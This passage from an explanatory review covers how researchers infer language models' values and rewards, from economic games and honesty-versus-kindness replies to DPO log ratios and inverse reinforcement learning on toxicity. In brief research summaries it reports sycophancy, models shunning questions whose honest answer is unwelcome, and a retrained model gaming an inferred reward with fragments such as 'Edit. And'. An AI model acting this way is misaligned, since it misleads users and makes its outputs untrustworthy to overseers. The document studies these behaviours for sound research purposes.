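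Those reasons also suggest that the model may have false beliefs about the game. The response mentioned that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if the second player rejects the offer. Suppose a selfish model confuses the two games and expects the other player to accept an offer of half every time but an offer of 10 per cent only half the time. Offering half is then worth 0.5, and offering 10 per cent is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the model would offer half without caring about fairness. To rule this out, the researchers could ask each model what would happen after a rejection.

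The wording of the game also affected the offers. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1 per cent when advising a player, 16 per cent when the prompt addressed it as a player, and 44 per cent when the prompt described the game from outside and asked it to take the player's role. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The trader's payoffs are the same as in the original game, but the other party is now an institutional buyer, so someone who cares about fairness might see no reason to give it money.

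The researchers also changed the offers by altering the models' internal calculations. They steered a model using the difference between its internal state when told to be fair and its state when told to optimise rationally. They derived this difference from the currency version, but it also shifted offers in the original game. This suggests that the inferred weights correspond to something inside the models that carries over between descriptions, even though the offers change.

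### Honest, kind or keen to seem so?

Another way to infer weights is to study what a model says when the truth is unwelcome. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, used scenes such as a person asking an expert what she thought of their cake. The prompt gives the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and eight possible replies. A softmax model explains the choice of reply by adding up three terms:

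- informational weight × the log probability that the listener infers the true rating
- social weight × the rating that the listener infers on average
- presentational weight × the log probability that the listener infers the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

People who try to be both honest and kind tend to describe a one-star cake indirectly, for example as "not amazing". To interpret such a reply, the observer needs to know what the speaker takes the phrase to mean. Murthy and colleagues measured this by asking the models separately whether an expert who gave a certain rating thought the cake was "not amazing". Like the probabilities in the diagnosis study, this information has to come from a separate question because the choices can't supply it.

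The study covered Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. Versions that reasoned before answering projected more honesty relative to kindness. On a scale from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty, a small amount of reasoning raised the inferred balance by 0.23, and more reasoning did not raise it further. Prompts to be informative or to make the listener feel good changed the models' weights in the expected directions, but more sharply than the same instructions change people's weights.

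Prompting a model to make the listener feel good mainly increased the presentational weight and reduced the informational one. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a sign of sycophancy, in which a model puts more weight on seeming kind than on being kind or informative. They propose checking this on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

The inferred weights predicted held-out replies with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. The inferred weights therefore contain some information, but random weights are an easy standard to beat. In one version of the prompt, the model has to predict what the expert would be most likely to say. An accurate answer may reflect the model's beliefs about people instead of how it would reply itself. Murthy and colleagues also used versions that address the model as the speaker or as an assistant,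 and averaged the results.

### From choices to later behaviour

The diagnoses, cake reviews and divisions of money were all hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier research for describing answers to hypothetical questions as revealed preferences. They made 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the chosen one. They cut off the output early for the longest tasks, but the models had not been told this when they chose.

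They estimated a score for each task using a softmax model with an extra term for the order of the options. The term serves as a baseline, since a model with no preference between tasks might still tend to pick the first one. For six of the 20 models, position alone gave one of two equally attractive questions at least a 76 per cent chance of being chosen.

The models tended to avoid questions when the person asking would not want to hear the honest answer. The estimated penalty implies that they would choose an otherwise identical question over one of these about 86 per cent of the time. They were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, even with the same amount of text to write. Wang and colleagues caution that features they didn't label could explain some of these preferences, as water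 could explain an apparent preference for meadow.

Their models include GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the diagnosis study did not test. More capable models were less likely to prefer one question to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Newer models might therefore make more consistent diagnoses, but consistent choices between tasks don't show how a model weighs medical errors.

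Accurate predictions of a model's held-out choices aren't enough to establish that its preferences will influence its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The inferred utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. But according to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use these preferences to improve the models' performance on tasks. The models may not care about the outcomes in a way that affects their work, or they may already have been doing as well as they could.

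### Agents that act over many steps

When a model makes a series of decisions, the observer must also separate the model's preferences from its planning. Suppose a player in a repeated game gives away 1 and expects to get 1.5 back in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is worth 1.35, so even a selfish player would share. In the last round nothing comes back, so a selfish player would stop sharing.

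*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers models' preferences from their answers to separate questions, then uses those preferences to predict the outcomes of the final round of several games. Planning and discounting no longer affect the best choice in that round, so they can't explain a wrong prediction. The predicted and actual outcomes differed most consistently in how much money the models earned for themselves. Differences in partners' earnings and in environmental outcomes depended on the game and the model. The study also infers preferences from behaviour in the games, taking into account how far ahead a model plans and how much it discounts the future.

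Cook and colleagues tried to infer models' patience from how they responded to job offers. The model plays an unemployed worker who each day can accept an offered wage permanently or collect unemployment benefit and wait for another offer. The lowest wage a model accepts should reveal its discount factor, since a more patient worker holds out for a better offer. The larger models usually had a clear minimum, but the smallest accepted almost every offer. All the models sometimes behaved in ways that no discount factor could explain, such as accepting less than the unemployment benefit.

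Where the researchers could infer a discount factor, it averaged between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the prompt. At a discount factor of 0.5 a day, a payment a week away would be worth less than 1 per cent of the same payment now. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Goli and Singh that also found language models less patient than people. But in the job-search prompt, the researchers told the models to maximise their lifetime income, so the models had no reason to discount the future beyond the stated risk of dying. A model that accepts a low wage may therefore be bad at working out the value of waiting, and someone using this method would mistake that for impatience.

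The inferred patience also depended on how the task was described. Presenting it as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the discount factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Cook and colleagues suggest that some models recognised the job-search problem from economics and drew on what they had read about it, which would explain part of the difference.

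## Language models compared with their untrained selves

To infer how much weight a language model gives to different considerations from its diagnoses or job choices, an observer has to make assumptions about its beliefs and planning. An observer who has copies of the model from before and after it was trained on human preferences can instead compare how likely each version is to give a particular answer, with the earlier version as the baseline. The earlier version has already learned to predict text and usually to imitate good answers, so it is untrained only in the sense that it has had no preference training.

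Preference training itself involves inverse reinforcement learning, because developers have to infer a reward from what people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews recent work from this point of view.

### Reward minus a penalty

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer they prefer. They then fit a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, on the assumption that people choose by the softmax rule. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model write high-scoring answers, but subtract a penalty for departing from the earlier version. For each prompt x, the training maximises

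average of r(x,y) − β × D(π, π₀).

Here y is an answer, π and π₀ are the probabilities under the new and earlier versions of the model, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was also the control cost for the worms. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the language model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

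The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(x,y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z(x) − β × D(π, π*).

Training can't change Z(x), and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero and π equals π*. This is the same formula as for an animal making a single choice among habitats, with the earlier model as availability and β as the noise scale. If training has reached the optimum, the reward is therefore

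r(x,y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the two versions give three of the possible answers to a prompt with these probabilities:

| Answer | Before | After | 0.1 × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 0.16 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| C | 40% | 20% | −0.07 |

The inferred reward for A is higher than for B by 0.1 × ln 5, or about 0.16. C has the lowest reward of the three, and the trained model gives it most often only because the earlier model gave it even more often. With a penalty of 0.2, the same probabilities would imply that A's reward is 0.32 higher than B's.

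Direct preference optimisation uses this identity to train a model without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues put the log ratio in place of the reward in the softmax rule for people's choices. Z(x) cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(β × log ratio of B − β × log ratio of A)].

Developers then adjust the language model's own probabilities to make people's recorded choices as likely as possible. In the example, the model predicts that people prefer A to B 54 per cent of the time.

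### An unknown constant for each prompt

The log ratios leave out β ln Z(x), which depends on the rewards of all the possible answers. Suppose one prompt asks for a birthday greeting, and answers A and B have rewards of 5.16 and 5. Another asks how to make a poison, and every reward is 10 lower, so the corresponding two answers have rewards of −4.84 and −5. If the earlier model gives corresponding answers the same probabilities, training changes those probabilities in the same way. The log ratios are then identical for the two prompts, so a high log ratio can belong to a good answer or to the least bad of several terrible ones.

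Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither people's choices between those answers nor the best policy. Developers can therefore ignore the constant, but it matters to an observer who wants to compare the rewards of answers to different prompts, such as a certain greeting and a certain refusal. The observer can still check whether the difference in reward between a polite greeting and a rude one is larger than the difference between a refusal and poison instructions.

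### Training that stops early

If people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, the difference in reward is 1. With a penalty of 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(10), about 22,000. In the example, this would raise the odds from 0.4 to about 8,800. They rose only to 2, so either the reward model hardly distinguished the two answers or training stopped long before the optimum. The probabilities would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which happened.

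Stopping training early can distort the ranking of answers by log ratio, because it doesn't shrink every log ratio by the same factor. Reinforcement learning learns from the answers that the model writes, so common answers tend to change first. If each answer had its own adjustable parameter, the first step of training would change that parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two answers had the same above-average reward but started at 20 and 2 per cent, the common one's log ratio would rise ten times as much as the rare one's, relative to an answer of average reward. An observer would wrongly conclude that the common answer had a much higher reward.

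### Any two models define a reward

The training may also have had nothing to do with rewards. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, for any two models there is some reward that makes the second the optimum of penalised training from the first. They compared Google's Gemma 2 with Meta's Llama 3, although neither company trained its model from the other's. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama was highest for "Freedom" and close to its lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families.

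Nobody trained Gemma on such a reward. The log ratio accurately describes how the models' answers differ, but it estimates a training reward only if the observer knows that this kind of training produced the difference. A model trained to copy cookbooks would also show high log ratios for recipes, even though nobody had rewarded it for writing them.

Very unlikely words cause a practical problem because their log ratios can be large. A meaningless string that goes from one chance in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, compared with 1.6 for answer A, although neither model is likely to write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the word's average probability under the two models, which gives about 0.1 for A and almost nothing for the string. But an answer that rose from 0.2 to 1 per cent would score only a tenth as much as A, even though the identity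 gives both the same reward. The weighted score measures how much a word contributes to the visible difference between the models, not its reward.

To test the score, Christian and colleagues made an "authoritarian" Gemma by training it to use ten words associated with respect for authority. The weighted score recovered those words better than the other measures they tried. This shows that the score can find a deliberate change in vocabulary, but the model learned that change by imitating examples, so there was no reward to recover.

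The scores also apply to single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. High-scoring tokens included "Har" and "Lib", whose scores presumably depend on how the word continues. As with the bus manager's decisions, the log ratio of one token in a longer answer includes the value of what usually follows it.

### Judging new answers

If the log ratio has captured a reward, it should also rank answers that the model did not see in training. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the log ratio with separate reward models, which are language models with an added layer that outputs a score. Both kinds started from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and learned from the same human or automated preferences. The table shows how often each kind ranked the preferred answer higher.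 Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | General chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same maths dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Another maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

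The log ratio did worse on new wordings but better when models trained on chat had to judge maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work.

In a simpler experiment, paraphrasing the answers almost completely reversed the preference measured by the log ratio. The researchers trained models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both the log ratio and the separate reward models ranked the original answers perfectly. The reward models also ranked all the paraphrased answers correctly, but the log ratio was right only about 2 per cent of the time.

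Razin and colleagues trace this to how the two methods learn. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the whole answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. The log ratio depends on the probability of each token, and raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning. If training favours "I agree", the probability of "I concur" can fall, and an observer might wrongly infer that training punished agreement.

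The experiments also show that a model can judge answers well by this method without being able to write them, which rules out a popular alternative explanation. In one task, the models had to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The log ratio identified 99.3 per cent of the correct routes in new pairs, although the models never managed to write one.

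Zhou and Li (2026) test in *RMGAP* whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. They wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote prompts that each suited one answer. One prompt, for example, asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. One comparison used two versions of Tulu 3 with the same underlying language model. The log ratio ranked 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 62.7 per cent for the separate reward model. The log ratio picked the best of the four answers 31.1 per cent of the time and the separate model 39.3 per cent. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, not far below the log ratio's result.

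The unknown constants can't explain these errors, because both studies compare answers to the same prompt. Separate reward models aren't a neutral standard either. Christian and colleagues found that, among ten leading ones, those built on Llama favoured words about achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The difference appeared even with the same preference data, so part of what looks like human preference comes from the underlying language model.

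### Inferring a reward against toxicity

An observer may have a model's answers but not its probabilities. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024, since revised), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues inferred rewards from text written by two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had first trained each model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew which reward they were trying to recover.

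They then treated that reward as unknown. They paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the earlier one, and looked for a weighted sum of the language model's internal features that scored the non-toxic text higher. Like Ng and Russell's linear program, their method favours large margins between the two scores. It also penalises a pair more heavily if the toxic text scores higher.

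The paper's summary reports an accuracy of up to 85 per cent "in predicting human preferences", but the detailed results give 84.2 per cent for the smaller model and 88.5 per cent for the larger. These figures measure how accurately the inferred reward sorted 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, into toxic and non-toxic. They don't measure how closely the inferred reward matched the original in other respects, or how well it would predict which of two acceptable answers a person prefers.

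The researchers also selected the text by its toxicity, so the program could have learned to recognise toxic language from that selection, regardless of what preference training had changed. This seems less likely because accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, when the preference training had gone badly. But the badly trained models also produced text that mixed toxic and non-toxic language, which would have made the selection less informative.

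Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 training passes. For the smaller model, they show eight rewards that sorted sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some gave toxic sentences very low scores, while others mainly gave harmless sentences high scores. The researchers see this variety as a strength, because the rewards might represent different human preferences and a developer could choose among them. But all eight come from the same training run on the same data, so their differences are not evidence that people disagree.

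The differences matter if a developer uses the rewards for training. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty, so two rewards that rank sentences in the same order can change a model by different amounts.

The researchers used inferred rewards to train the models again. For the smaller model, the probability of a toxic continuation on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.7 per cent with the original reward and 6.2 per cent with an inferred one. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7 per cent to 22.2 per cent with the original reward and 22.3 per cent with an inferred one. The larger model's result is weak evidence about the inferred reward, because even the original reward barely reduced toxicity.

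### A distribution over rewards

Some of the same researchers later replaced the single estimate with a distribution in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). For each prompt, they compared one answer from the trained model with one from the earlier model. They assumed that the softmax rule gives the probability that the trained model's answer wins, and used Bayesian inference to find which feature weights were plausible.

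Such pairs contain the same information as the log ratio. For answers A and B from the example, the odds that A came from the trained model are (10% × 5%)/(5% × 2%), or 5 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is the difference between the two answers' log ratios. With enough pairs and a flexible enough reward, an observer could therefore estimate the log ratios without seeing any probabilities.

Bou and colleagues use a less flexible reward, a weighted sum of features of the answer alone. This puts answers to all prompts on one scale, but only because they assume that an answer has the same reward whatever the prompt. The data still don't determine the constant for each prompt.

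On toxicity, the average of the distribution ranked 75.2 per cent of pairs correctly for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3 per cent for one with 8 billion. The probabilities it assigned to pairs were off by about 4 to 5 percentage points on average. Bou and colleagues then tested whether the distribution accurately represented uncertainty.

The researchers divided the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. The distribution narrowed each time, which they interpret as a reduction in the ambiguity of the reward. But exact Bayesian inference gives the same result whether the data arrive together or in parts, so dividing them into rounds can't reduce ambiguity by itself. The researchers also approximate the distribution by treating the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others. If two features always occur together,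 the data can't separate their weights, but the approximate range for each weight would still narrow as more data came in.

In another test, they added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and checked whether uncertainty about the reward could identify the answers to those prompts. When they compared an answer to an altered prompt with an answer to an unaltered one, the uncertainty was higher for the first 86 to 88 per cent of the time. The average inferred reward distinguished the two 63 to 70 per cent of the time, and a toxicity classifier's score did little better than guessing.

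Uncertainty also rose with an answer's distance from the training data (correlation 0.989). Much of this follows from the method, because uncertain weights affect the total score more when an answer's features are far from average. The correlation makes the uncertainty useful as a warning about unusual text, but doesn't show that the true reward lies within the reported range.

Training new models on the inferred rewards was a more demanding test, because training favours any text that scores well, including kinds absent from the original pairs. A model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as with the original classifier. Accuracy on the pairs would not have revealed the problem, since a reward inferred in a single round ranked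 76.0 per cent of them correctly, slightly more than the final reward.

Using the toxicity classifier as the true reward favoured the method, because the classifier and the inferred reward both score an answer without considering the prompt. Helpfulness, however, depends on the prompt. When Bou and colleagues applied the method to helpfulness, it ranked about 73 per cent of pairs correctly, and using the larger Llama model raised this by less than half a percentage point.
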